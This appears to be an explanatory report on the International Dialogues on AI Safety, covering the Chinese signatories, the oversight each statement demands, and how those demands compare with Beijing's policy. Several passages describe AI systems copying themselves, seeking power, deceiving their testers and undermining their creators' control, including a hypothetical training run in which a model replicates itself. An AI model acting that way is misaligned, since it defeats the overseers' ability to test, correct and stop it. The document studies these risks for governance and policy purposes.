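# Chinese scientists' support for international AI oversight, and how it compares with Beijing's policy

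## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and who from China signed their statements?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings where scientists from China and Western countries discuss the most serious risks of artificial intelligence. At the end of each meeting, the participants sign a joint statement on what governments and AI developers should do about those risks. The five meetings so far took place near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025, and in London in April 2026. Each statement goes by the name of its city.

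The Chinese signatories include a Turing Award winner, a former president of the search company Baidu, a former diplomat and two staff members of a research academy under the industry ministry. Across the five statements, they have asked governments to draw red lines for AI, require developers to register powerful models and set up an international body for AI safety. China's Foreign Ministry has issued its own proposals, the Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, the month of the first meeting, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, the day after the fourth meeting closed. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese official statements by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, gives both dates. Comparing the scientists with their government requires some care about who signed and which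 Chinese documents count as policy.

### How the series began and who runs it

Four professors convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to FAR.AI Staff's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the meeting was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare further cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

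The meeting took place before 31 October 2023, the day of the press release. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, dates the meeting to "earlier this month". Some listings, including FAR.AI's own *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, give the date of the press release instead.

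People close to the dialogues compare them to scientific contacts during the Cold War. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article for the magazine of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, cites the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met from 1957 onwards and helped bring about several arms control treaties. The article wrongly places the first dialogue meeting at Bletchley Park. Bengio made a similar comparison to American and Soviet scientists in a September 2024 interview with Meaghan Tobin of the New York Times. So far the resemblance is mostly in form, since the dialogues have produced statements but no treaty.

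FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does research on AI safety, organised the first meeting with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation. Two people who had worked on it, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has run every meeting since. SAIF began as a project hosted legally and financially by FAR.AI. One FAR.AI account dates their separation to the second half of 2024, while another, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), announced on 1 May 2025 that it was complete, so the process probably began in 2024 and ended in 2025. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, still sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

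American philanthropy provides at least some of the money for IDAIS. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The partner for the 2024 meeting in China was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and the partners for the 2025 meeting there were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IDAIS is best described as a joint Chinese and Western initiative, since two of its four founders work at Tsinghua.

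| Statement | Dates | Place and hosts | Theme | Main Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 (released on the 31st) | Ditchley Park; FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | A first joint strategy on risks from advanced AI | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace; SAIF, BAAI | Red lines | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
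| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci; SAIF, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good; emergency preparedness | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai; SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of control | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT), Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |
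| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society; SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

### How the participants draft and sign a statement

Most of the drafting seems to happen at the meetings. In Beijing, participants spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and ended it with an agreed text on red lines. They took this to Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, they worked on the statement for the first half of the event and discussed it with policy experts in the second, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), which gives the start date as 6 September, a day later than most accounts. In London,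 scientists and governance specialists drafted and signed a statement over three days, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. None of these reports makes clear who writes the first draft, so it is hard to tell how much of a given sentence came from the Chinese side.

At least one text appears to have changed late. Gardels printed what was most likely a late draft of the Venice statement, in which independent safety research funds would grow to a third of AI research and development. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the final version as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), which says the funds should reach "a significant fraction" of global spending. The two versions also differ in how they define a safety case, a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough to train further or deploy.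 A third was the share that the Oxford signatories had asked developers to spend a year earlier. Somebody at Venice may have found that figure too specific, though there is no way to tell who.

The statements appear in English with an official Chinese translation, and the two do not always match. At the end of the London statement, the English text says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like careless translation rather than anything political, but the English is the better version to check when wording matters, because Tsinghua AIR labels it the original.

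Some signatories of the Venice statement took part in the meeting remotely, including Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, as Tobin reported, and Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, as Tsinghua AIR noted. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted but is not listed among its signatories. The signatories also vary in seniority, and include SAIF's own staff and a doctoral student at ETH Zurich.

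### Counting the Chinese signatories

The counts below cover people whose main post is at an institution in mainland China, so they exclude Dawn Song at Berkeley, Yang-Hui He in London and the signatories from Singapore. They list people with two posts under the affiliation they are best known for. Yao is under Tsinghua, though he also heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Huang Tiejun is under BAAI, though he is also a professor at Peking University; and Tang Jie is under the company Zhipu, though he also teaches at Tsinghua. Sorting these cases differently would change a few figures by one or two.

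The Oxford names are the ones CHAI published. The names for the next three meetings come from a copy of the IDAIS website made before the London meeting, with Zhang Ya-Qin added for Venice.

| Kind of institution | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| State-backed laboratory (BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
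| State research body (Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Other (Concordia AI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 25 |

Twenty-five people at Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four statements. The group is small, and its university signatories are mostly from Tsinghua, which accounts for six of the nine. The rest are from Peking University and Fudan. Who signed also varied with the host. Three people from BAAI signed in Beijing, where BAAI was the partner, but none did in Shanghai, where the signatories included two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two professors from Fudan.

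The signatories from industry matter because registration or a delayed release would affect them directly. Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of the large language model developer Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also signed in Beijing, as did Edward Tian, an investor who chairs the software company AsiaInfo. Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security firm RealAI, signed in both Beijing and Shanghai. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or DeepSeek is on any of the four lists, and Baidu's only link to them is Zhang Ya-Qin, who used to work there. ByteDance's presence should not be given too much weight, because Li is its head of research, not its chief executive.

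Two signatories of the Shanghai statement have closer ties to a ministry than any of the others. Wei Kai directs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Hu Naying works in the same institute. Both also chair working groups in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Their ministry ties make their signatures interesting, but don't make the statement a ministry position.

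Zhang Ya-Qin almost certainly signed the Venice statement, although some versions of the organisers' list omit his name. His institute, Tsinghua AIR, reported in Chinese that he attended and joined the appeal to governments. Its English notice, *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), named him among the scientists who convened and described the statement as "signed by the scientists". FAR.AI's announcement included his praise for the series. A New York Times photo caption listed him among those who had called for international collaboration, and Al-Sibai's *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, in the magazine Futurism, treated him as a signatory. This evidence is indirect, but a convenor who attended and publicised the text through his own institute would be very unlikely to decline to sign it, whereas names often go missing from web pages.

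Xue Lan is listed as a signatory of the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, but he is not among the 19 names on the Oxford list. Accounts that say he has been signing since October 2023 date his first signature about five months too early.

Less information is available about who signed the London statement. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, names the four original convenors and adds that numerous other researchers signed. This confirms that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all five statements, but not whether Xue, Fu or anyone from a Chinese company signed the London statement.

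### Six people who recur

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) is the group's senior scientist and, according to the University of Oxford (2024), China's first Turing Award winner. He is dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua, where many founders of leading Chinese technology companies took his course. His link to the state is his job at a public university, and the posts listed beside his signature include no government office.

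Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu before becoming the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which has a joint research centre with ByteDance. He is also a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state academy.

Xue Lan works on policy rather than computer science. He is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua and directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance, a policy research institute with links to the government. He, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Fudan professor Gao Qiqi also co-wrote a paper on AI risks with an international group of experts, published in May 2024, so all four have put their names to such warnings outside the dialogues too.

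Fu Ying, who served in the Chinese foreign ministry, is the only career diplomat of the six. At the time of the Venice meeting, she directed Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main scientific research organisation, where he directs a centre on AI ethics and governance. He has been a member of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI. He signed the first three statements but is not listed among the signatories of the Shanghai statement.

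Zhang HongJiang, who is not related to Zhang Ya-Qin, was the founding chairman of BAAI. He signed the first three statements too. Huang Tiejun had taken over as chairman by the time of the Beijing meeting, and both men signed its statement. BAAI has closer links with government than a private laboratory would, but Zhang HongJiang is also a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering, and his standing is as much international as official.

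### The terms in the statements

A *red line* is something that an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. One example from the Beijing statement is an AI system copying itself without a human deciding that it should. In ordinary risk management, by contrast, a regulator weighs harm against benefit case by case.

*Registration* is a duty to report a model or a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to a government authority once it passes a set threshold. China already has a similar-sounding procedure called *filing*, in which providers submit public-facing AI services to the cyberspace regulator. Filing applies only to those services, so a very powerful model that a company keeps for internal use could pass a registration threshold without needing a filing.

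*Verification* means checking another party's safety claims without relying on trust. Independent audits are one method, and the Venice signatories also had in mind software that records what a developer has done and mechanisms built into AI chips. A government might check a company or, more ambitiously, another state.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous, because copies are on computers that the developer does not control.

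### What counts as Chinese policy

In this comparison, official policy means a position issued by a Chinese Party or state body. A speech by Yao is not policy, nor is a report by researchers at CAICT or a paper from a state-backed laboratory, even if officials read and like it. Foreign commentary sometimes treats all of these as policy, which makes the Chinese government seem to hold conflicting positions.

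Official documents also differ in authority, and can reasonably be ranked by the issuer's place in the Party and the state. Decisions of the Party's central bodies and speeches by its leaders rank highest. Tobin reported that a major Party meeting in July 2024 called for a system to regulate AI safety. Premier Li Qiang, who called for a global AI governance framework at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025, is the second-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, according to MIRI. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing sits one level down, in the 24-member Politburo, but he attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as Xi Jinping's special representative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. A speech given in that role carries more weight than his rank alone would give it.

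The ministries rank below the leadership. The Foreign Ministry's 2023 Initiative and 2025 Action Plan are the main texts on international governance. They are authoritative on what China tells other countries, but less informative about what its regulators will require of Chinese companies.

Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national standards committee for cybersecurity, ranks lower still. It published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and, according to MIRI, a version 3.0 in 2026. Such frameworks are guidance from specialists with an official mandate. They often go into far more detail than a premier would, so the most specific Chinese text on a technical risk may well be one of the less authoritative ones.

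The political rank of some documents, such as the July 2024 Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, is hard to judge. A city leader, Shanghai Party secretary Chen Jining, announced the declaration in a national setting, a WAIC opening ceremony where Premier Li also spoke, as Concordia AI reported. Political rank also differs from legal force. Laws and the regulations issued under them bind companies, but a leader's speech or a diplomatic initiative does not, however senior its author.

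A demand by the scientists *tracks* official policy if an official text includes it, *exceeds* policy if official texts support the same aim but don't go as far, and *diverges* from policy if they take the opposite position. Suppose the scientists want every developer to report large training runs. That demand would track policy if a regulation required these reports, exceed it if a ministry document only encouraged them, and diverge from it if officials decided to exempt developers from reporting.

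The same demand may match a TC260 framework but go further than anything the Foreign Ministry has issued, so each comparison has to name the issuing body. Official texts may also omit a point, which is weak evidence either way. If related policy supports the scientists' position, it makes most sense to read the omission as Beijing stopping short of their demand. Otherwise, the question is best left open.

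## What oversight do the five statements ask governments to build?

The signatories describe oversight at two levels. Each government would track the most powerful models on its territory and make developers show that those models are safe, and governments would hold one another to similar standards. All five statements include national oversight, though thedetails change. For international oversight, the signatories first propose a loose "coordination process" in Oxford, then a body with specific tasks in 2024. In London in 2026, they drop most of the international level and ask for no new international organisation.

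The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts propose looser arrangements than the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate that people often suggest as a model for AI, and none of them mentions it. These arrangements would mostly deal with governments' rules rather than inspect companies' computers.

### Oxford: national rules and a coordination process

The first meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, and only some of the 20 or more participants signed the statement. IDAIS (2023) mostly recommends domestic regulation. It calls for mandatory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. If a company released such a model for anyone to download, a university that adapted and ran a copy would also have to register. The Beijing and Venice statements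 do not repeat this point about copies.

Registration is meant to let governments see risks they currently miss. The signatories also want governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, risk management policies, and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside evaluations and after release. The predictions would give regulators a fairly simple check, since a developer whose predictions are repeatedly wrong probably doesn't understand its own system very well.

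The strictest demand is for a shutdown power. Governments would define red lines, and if a system crossed one, its operators would have to terminate it immediately, along with every copy. The signatories don't specify the red lines, but they say developers should satisfy regulators that a system won't cross them, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. The shutdown power seems hard to apply to open-weight models, because a government would know who holds a copy only if the holders registered, and a single unregistered copy would defeat the order.

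Internationally, the signatories ask for much less. They want governments to cooperate on the capacity to shut systems down, and the international community to create a "coordination process" for advanced AI. They also call for a global network of safety research and governance institutions. The demand for an international regulator came later and is not in the Oxford statement.

### Beijing: five red lines and a test for countries

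Five months later, the signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) wrote down the red lines that the Oxford group had left blank:

- **Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
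- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

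The line on deception helps keep the tests for the other lines reliable. If a model can hide what it is able to do, passing a test for self-replication is only weak evidence that it can't copy itself.

A developer could in principle test a system against the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception before release, because they concern what the system is able to do. The line on power seeking concerns how a system actually behaves, which may only become clear once people are using it. The words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" also need definitions before anybody could apply them. The signatories accepted this, and asked for methods to make the lines testable before there is a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also called the list non-exhaustive and promised to extend it at future dialogues, but neither the Venice nor the London text adds a line.

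The Beijing signatories proposed a more practical form of registration than the Oxford signatories had. The Oxford threshold for registration depended on capability, which a developer can't measure until it has trained at least part of the model. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register training runs as well as models, and allowed the threshold to depend on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. A developer can estimate compute in advance, so a government could learn about a run before it starts.

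In the biggest change, national regulators would adopt matching requirements, and an international audit would determine whether each country's regulations met the global standard. Unlike the Oxford audits, which were tests of developers, this one would test governments. A country's access to global markets would depend on the result. The signatories expected this to keep dangerous systems from being built anywhere, presumably because few countries with an AI industry would want to lose their foreign customers.

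They also called for multilateral institutions and agreements to govern the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. These institutions would have "enforcement mechanisms" to keep systems from crossing the red lines and to spread AI's benefits widely. This is the strongest language on international powers in the four full texts discussed here, but the signatories don't say what the mechanisms would be.

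### Venice: a body for national safety authorities

The Venice meeting in September 2024 focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which contains the series' most detailed plan for an international body.

Under the plan, each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory, and these authorities would draw up a global contingency plan together. An international body would then bring the authorities together and help them develop and audit safety regulations. It would also ensure that states adopt, at a minimum, model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories don't define "tripwire", but the official Chinese translation, published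 by Tsinghua AIR, uses a phrase meaning "early-warning trigger point". They probably meant an agreed sign of danger that sets off a response.

Over time, the body could also set verification standards and commit to using verification methods to enforce national safety rules. The penalties could include loss of market access. The Beijing statement had firmly recommended that penalty, but the signatories now gave it only as an example of a possible later step. They called the body an initial coordination mechanism and said that states would eventually have to move beyond it, towards a regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

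For developers, they proposed a Safety Assurance Framework built around *early-warning thresholds*, the levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, and the state could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or deployment. Independent auditors would examine models before release and have enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. Monitoring would continue after release, with automated checks that could shut a model down if somebody ran it in conditions the safety case didn't cover.

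Countries could have different versions of this framework, but the signatories wanted them to recognise one another's. The proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds were meant to build the trust this requires. They would pay for methods that let a state check a developer's test results, and whether its promised safeguards are in place, without exposing the developer's secrets. In future, the same methods might let states check each other's declarations of large training runs. The signatories argued that trusted verification had allowed states to commit to agreements in tense times before and could do so again. They presented this verification work as a research programme, so the international body's stronger powers would depend partly on techniques that did not yet exist.

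### Shanghai: red lines that others can check

In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories warned that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, noted in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) that much of the content echoed the earlier dialogues, but that those dialogues had treated the risks as mostly in the future.

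The organisers' summary on the IDAIS website lists three demands. Developers should have to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. The international community should establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design.

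Concordia AI describes the red lines as "behavioral", a shift from Beijing, where most of the lines concerned abilities. Behaviour may be easier to agree on, because an ability that some people could use to do harm can also have many harmless uses. But checks on behaviour often come later, because the behaviour has to occur first. Developers can partly get around this by provoking the behaviour in tests, which is one purpose of red-teaming.

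The statement keeps the international body from the Venice statement, with standards and verification as its two tasks. The summary does not mention registration, penalties or market access. After the meeting, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, as the Beijing group had done.

### London: a legal compact and no new body

The London statement of April 2026 concentrates on people using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The earlier groups had also worried about misuse, but they gave at least as much attention to AI systems escaping human control. In the English text that Tsinghua AIR published, the London signatories predict that non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

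Their main regulatory demand is testing before deployment. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds for cyber capability. A "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" would require any model that crossed a threshold to be tested, and its developer to delay the release if necessary. The delay would give defenders time to fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit, and it matters most for open-weight models.

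It is unclear what "legal compact" means. The parties seem to be governments and developers, which suggests a contract or national legislation more than a treaty between states. The Chinese translation supports this reading, because it uses 法律契约, which contains an ordinary word for a contract, rather than 条约, the usual word for a treaty.

The signatories also want leading AI jurisdictions to build their own capacity to evaluate models for cyber and biological risks. For biology, they suggest graded oversight similar to the biosafety levels that set a laboratory's precautions. The authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous systems, so that developers don't make the most important judgements alone. Until better defences exist, only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, could access the most dangerous biological capabilities and data. Developers of open-weight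 models would filter hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data, because few other safeguards survive once anyone can download and modify a model.

The London signatories still want countries to cooperate. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, call arrangements for sharing threat information among leading AI jurisdictions "essential", and welcome cooperation with Interpol. They also want countries to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would make it harder to obtain the ingredients for a pathogen. But they propose no new organisation to oversee any of this, and the London text includes no registration, international audit or method for one state to verify another's claims.

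The London statement also doesn't use the term "red line", which is odd given its subject. Its signatories report that some frontier systems can carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. These abilities sound close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Perhaps the signatories thought the line hadn't been reached, since it concerns attacks that a system carries out autonomously and they were mostly discussing attacks by people who use AI. They asked for access controls and delayed releases, not the immediate shutdown that the Oxford group had wanted for any system that crosses a red line.

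### How the demands rise and then narrow

The table lists the main oversight functions by statement. The Shanghai column is based on the organisers' summary and Concordia AI's account, which are shorter than the full statement, so "not mentioned" there is weaker evidence that the statement omits a function than "none" is in the other columns.

| Function | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
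|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | National and mandatory; includes open-source copies | National; includes training runs | National; international body ensures that states adopt it | Not mentioned | None |
| Audit | Third parties audit developers | International audit of countries' regulations | Third parties audit developers; states cooperate on auditing regulations | Evaluations and red-teaming; no auditor named | Pre-deployment tests; governments build capacity to evaluate models |
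| Standards | No international standards | Requirements that match across countries | Minimum measures for all states; later, standards for verification | International body coordinates | Governments and developers agree on cyber thresholds |
| Verification between states | None | Only through the international audit | Research now, possible use later | International body coordinates | None |
| Market access | None | Depends on the international audit | Possible penalty later | Not mentioned | None |
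| Enforcement | Shutdown of systems that cross a red line | Multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms | Incentives and penalties between states | Not mentioned | Legal compact on testing and delayed release |
| International institution | Coordination process | Multilateral institutions and agreements | One body for national safety authorities | One body for standards and verification | No new body |

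The signatories of the two 2024 statements, Beijing and Venice, clearly asked for more institutional oversight than the Oxford signatories had. The Beijing signatories asked for stronger powers than the Venice signatories, who described a more concrete institution but made most of its powers conditional. So the demands had begun to soften somewhat by September 2024, well before London.

The narrowing is also limited to international institutions. On national rules, the London group was in some ways firmer than its predecessors, since it explicitly rejected reliance on voluntary commitments and asked for delayed releases. A government that followed the whole London statement would regulate its AI companies quite heavily, but it wouldn't have to answer to anyone abroad for how it did so.

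Neither of the two Tsinghua reports on the London meeting explains why the proposal for an international body disappeared, so any explanation is a hypothesis. The most plausible one is the meeting's subject. If an attack could come within a year, it makes sense to ask for measures governments can take within a year, and a new international organisation would take much longer to set up. Tsinghua IIIS presents loss of control as one of the "broader set of challenges ahead", which fits the idea that the group set that problem aside for the meeting without dropping its earlier proposals.

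The subject may also have affected the need for verification. If each side worries that the other will secretly train a dangerous model, each needs a way to check on the other. Such checks are less necessary for stopping criminals from using AI to attack hospitals, because both governments already want to stop them and can do much of this by sharing information. But a model that one country releases carelessly can help criminals in another, so the United States and China would still have reason to check each other's testing.

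Politics could also have played a part. The signatories may have decided that governments were unlikely to create a body with real powers and that a more modest request was more likely to succeed. Or they may have seen less need for such a body after July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at WAIC, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. At the time, Yao described Shanghai as well placed to become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. But his remarks in that article don't show that the Chinese proposal influenced the London text, and this is the weakest of the explanations. A sixth dialogue on loss of control would be a good test, because if its signatories asked for an international body again, the choice of subject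 would look like the right explanation.

### One training run under the Beijing and Venice provisions

An example shows how much the London group left out. Suppose a government sets its registration threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company there plans a training run three times that size. These numbers are invented, because none of the statements gives any.

Under the Beijing provisions, the process would go roughly like this:

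1. The company registers the run with its own government. The government now knows about it and should have the means to restrict the distribution and operation of a dangerous model. The signatories don't say whether it could forbid the training itself.
2. The company has to show convincingly that the model won't cross any of the five red lines. For self-replication, engineers might place the model in a sealed computer environment with access to its own files and see whether it makes a working copy. The signatories would also accept quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, which would be more convincing but much harder to produce.
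3. The national regulator applies requirements that match those of other countries. It would presumably be the one to judge the company's evidence, although the signatories leave this open.
4. International auditors examine the country's regulations. If these meet the global standard, the company can sell its model abroad. If they don't, it loses access to foreign markets, even if its own safety work was excellent.

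The last step gives companies a reason to want good regulation at home, because their exports depend on it. But it punishes careful companies for their government's failures, and would do little to restrain a developer that only uses its model internally or sells it at home.

The same run would meet more checks under the Venice provisions:

1. The company registers the model and makes the required disclosures to the national safety authority. Its government has adopted these rules as part of the minimum that the international body is supposed to ensure.
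2. The company tests the model regularly for dangerous capabilities. As long as the results stay below the early-warning thresholds, limited testing is enough.
3. Halfway through training, the model manages to copy itself to another machine after an engineer gives it some hints. That is not yet replication without human help, but suppose that it passes the early-warning threshold. The company now has to write a safety case, and the government could require independent experts to approve it before training continues.
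4. Before release, outside auditors interview staff and inspect systems and records to check that the company's claims are true.
5. After release, monitoring continues. If a customer runs the model in conditions that the safety case didn't consider, an automated check shuts it down.
6. Other countries accept the national framework as equivalent to their own. Once the verification methods are good enough, they might also check the company's declarations for themselves, and restrict market access if they find a serious problem.

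The third step is the most important difference. It gives a government a clear point at which it could stop a training run before the model is finished. A government would have this power only if it chose to adopt it, because the signatories wrote that states "could" require approval. No international official deals directly with the company in either case. Decisions about the run are made nationally, and international oversight concerns whether the country's rules are good enough.

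### What the signatories left open

The thresholds are the most obvious gap in the statements. A low compute threshold would make dozens of developers register, and a high one only a handful. Any fixed number would become outdated as developers learned to get the same performance from less computation. A capability threshold would stay useful longer, but somebody would have to choose the tests. The London signatories at least said who should set the thresholds for cyber capabilities, though they gave developers a role in setting rules that developers would have to follow.

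The texts also don't make clear who the auditors would be. The Oxford and Venice groups wanted independent third parties but didn't say who would appoint or pay them. The Beijing group was even vaguer about its international audit. The auditors could be officials of a new organisation, private firms, or teams from other governments, and China and the United States might well accept one of these and refuse another.

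The Venice statement also leaves out rules on membership and voting, which would determine how much power its proposed body had. A unanimity rule would let any member block a finding against itself. Under majority voting, the countries with the most advanced AI might not join, which would leave the body with little to oversee.

The Venice group's only example of a sanction was the loss of market access, and it did not say how serious a violation would have to be or which markets it meant. The English text does not make clear who would impose the penalties, because it says only that the methods "can be mutually enforced". The Chinese translation from Tsinghua AIR is clearer that states would use rewards and penalties to supervise one another's implementation. On that reading, the body would set standards and its members would punish violations, which is much weaker than an organisation with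 its own enforcement powers.

The lack of this detail limits what the scientists' agreement shows, though it would be unreasonable to expect all of it from a few pages written over a few days. A Chinese and an American signatory could both support "enforcement mechanisms" while imagining quite different institutions, and readers could not tell from the texts.

### Do the Chinese and English versions of the London statement differ?

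They do, and in more places than the closing figures. Tsinghua AIR published both versions on the same page.

The main recommendation asks states to "commit to prevention efforts" in the English version, but to commit to *joint* efforts (共同努力) in the Chinese. A state could satisfy the English wording by acting alone. The difference is small in practice, since both versions also ask for coordination and single out the United States and China, but most people will see this sentence quoted. Tsinghua IIIS, reporting in English, wrote "coordinated prevention efforts", which is closer to the Chinese.

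The difference in how the English and Chinese texts define non-state actors is more serious. The English text defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese text defines them as actors without government authorisation, whose motives may include ideology or money. A private hacking group that carries out attacks for a government is arguably a non-governmental entity, so the English definition could cover it, but the Chinese definition would not because the group has government authorisation. A rogue official acts without authorisation but is hardly non-governmental. The difference has no legal effect in a scientists' statement, but if diplomats copied the definition into an agreement on sharing information about attackers, they could disagree about whether it included state-backed hackers.

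The mismatched figures for the money and lives at stake matter less, since neither affects what the signatories want governments to do. Where the English has "domestic capacity" to evaluate models, the Chinese has 自主, which suggests capacity that is independent or under a country's own control, not merely located there. One passage is slightly more pessimistic in Chinese, with some damage "hard to avoid" rather than "likely". Another is slightly less so, because significant damage is likely in the English but the Chinese uses a word that can mean "may". These look like ordinary translation choices. Only the definition of non-state actors would be worth correcting before anyone used the statement as a basis for negotiation.

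## Does Chinese policy accept the red lines the scientists proposed?

Chinese officials accept most of the reasoning behind the five Beijing red lines, but they have not adopted the lines. Official texts describe AI systems that copy themselves, seek power, spread knowledge about weapons, attack computers and deceive their testers. Officials mostly treat these as risks for developers and regulators to manage, whereas the scientists wanted limits that no system may cross. One of the five lines roughly matches official policy and the other four are stricter, but none conflicts with it.

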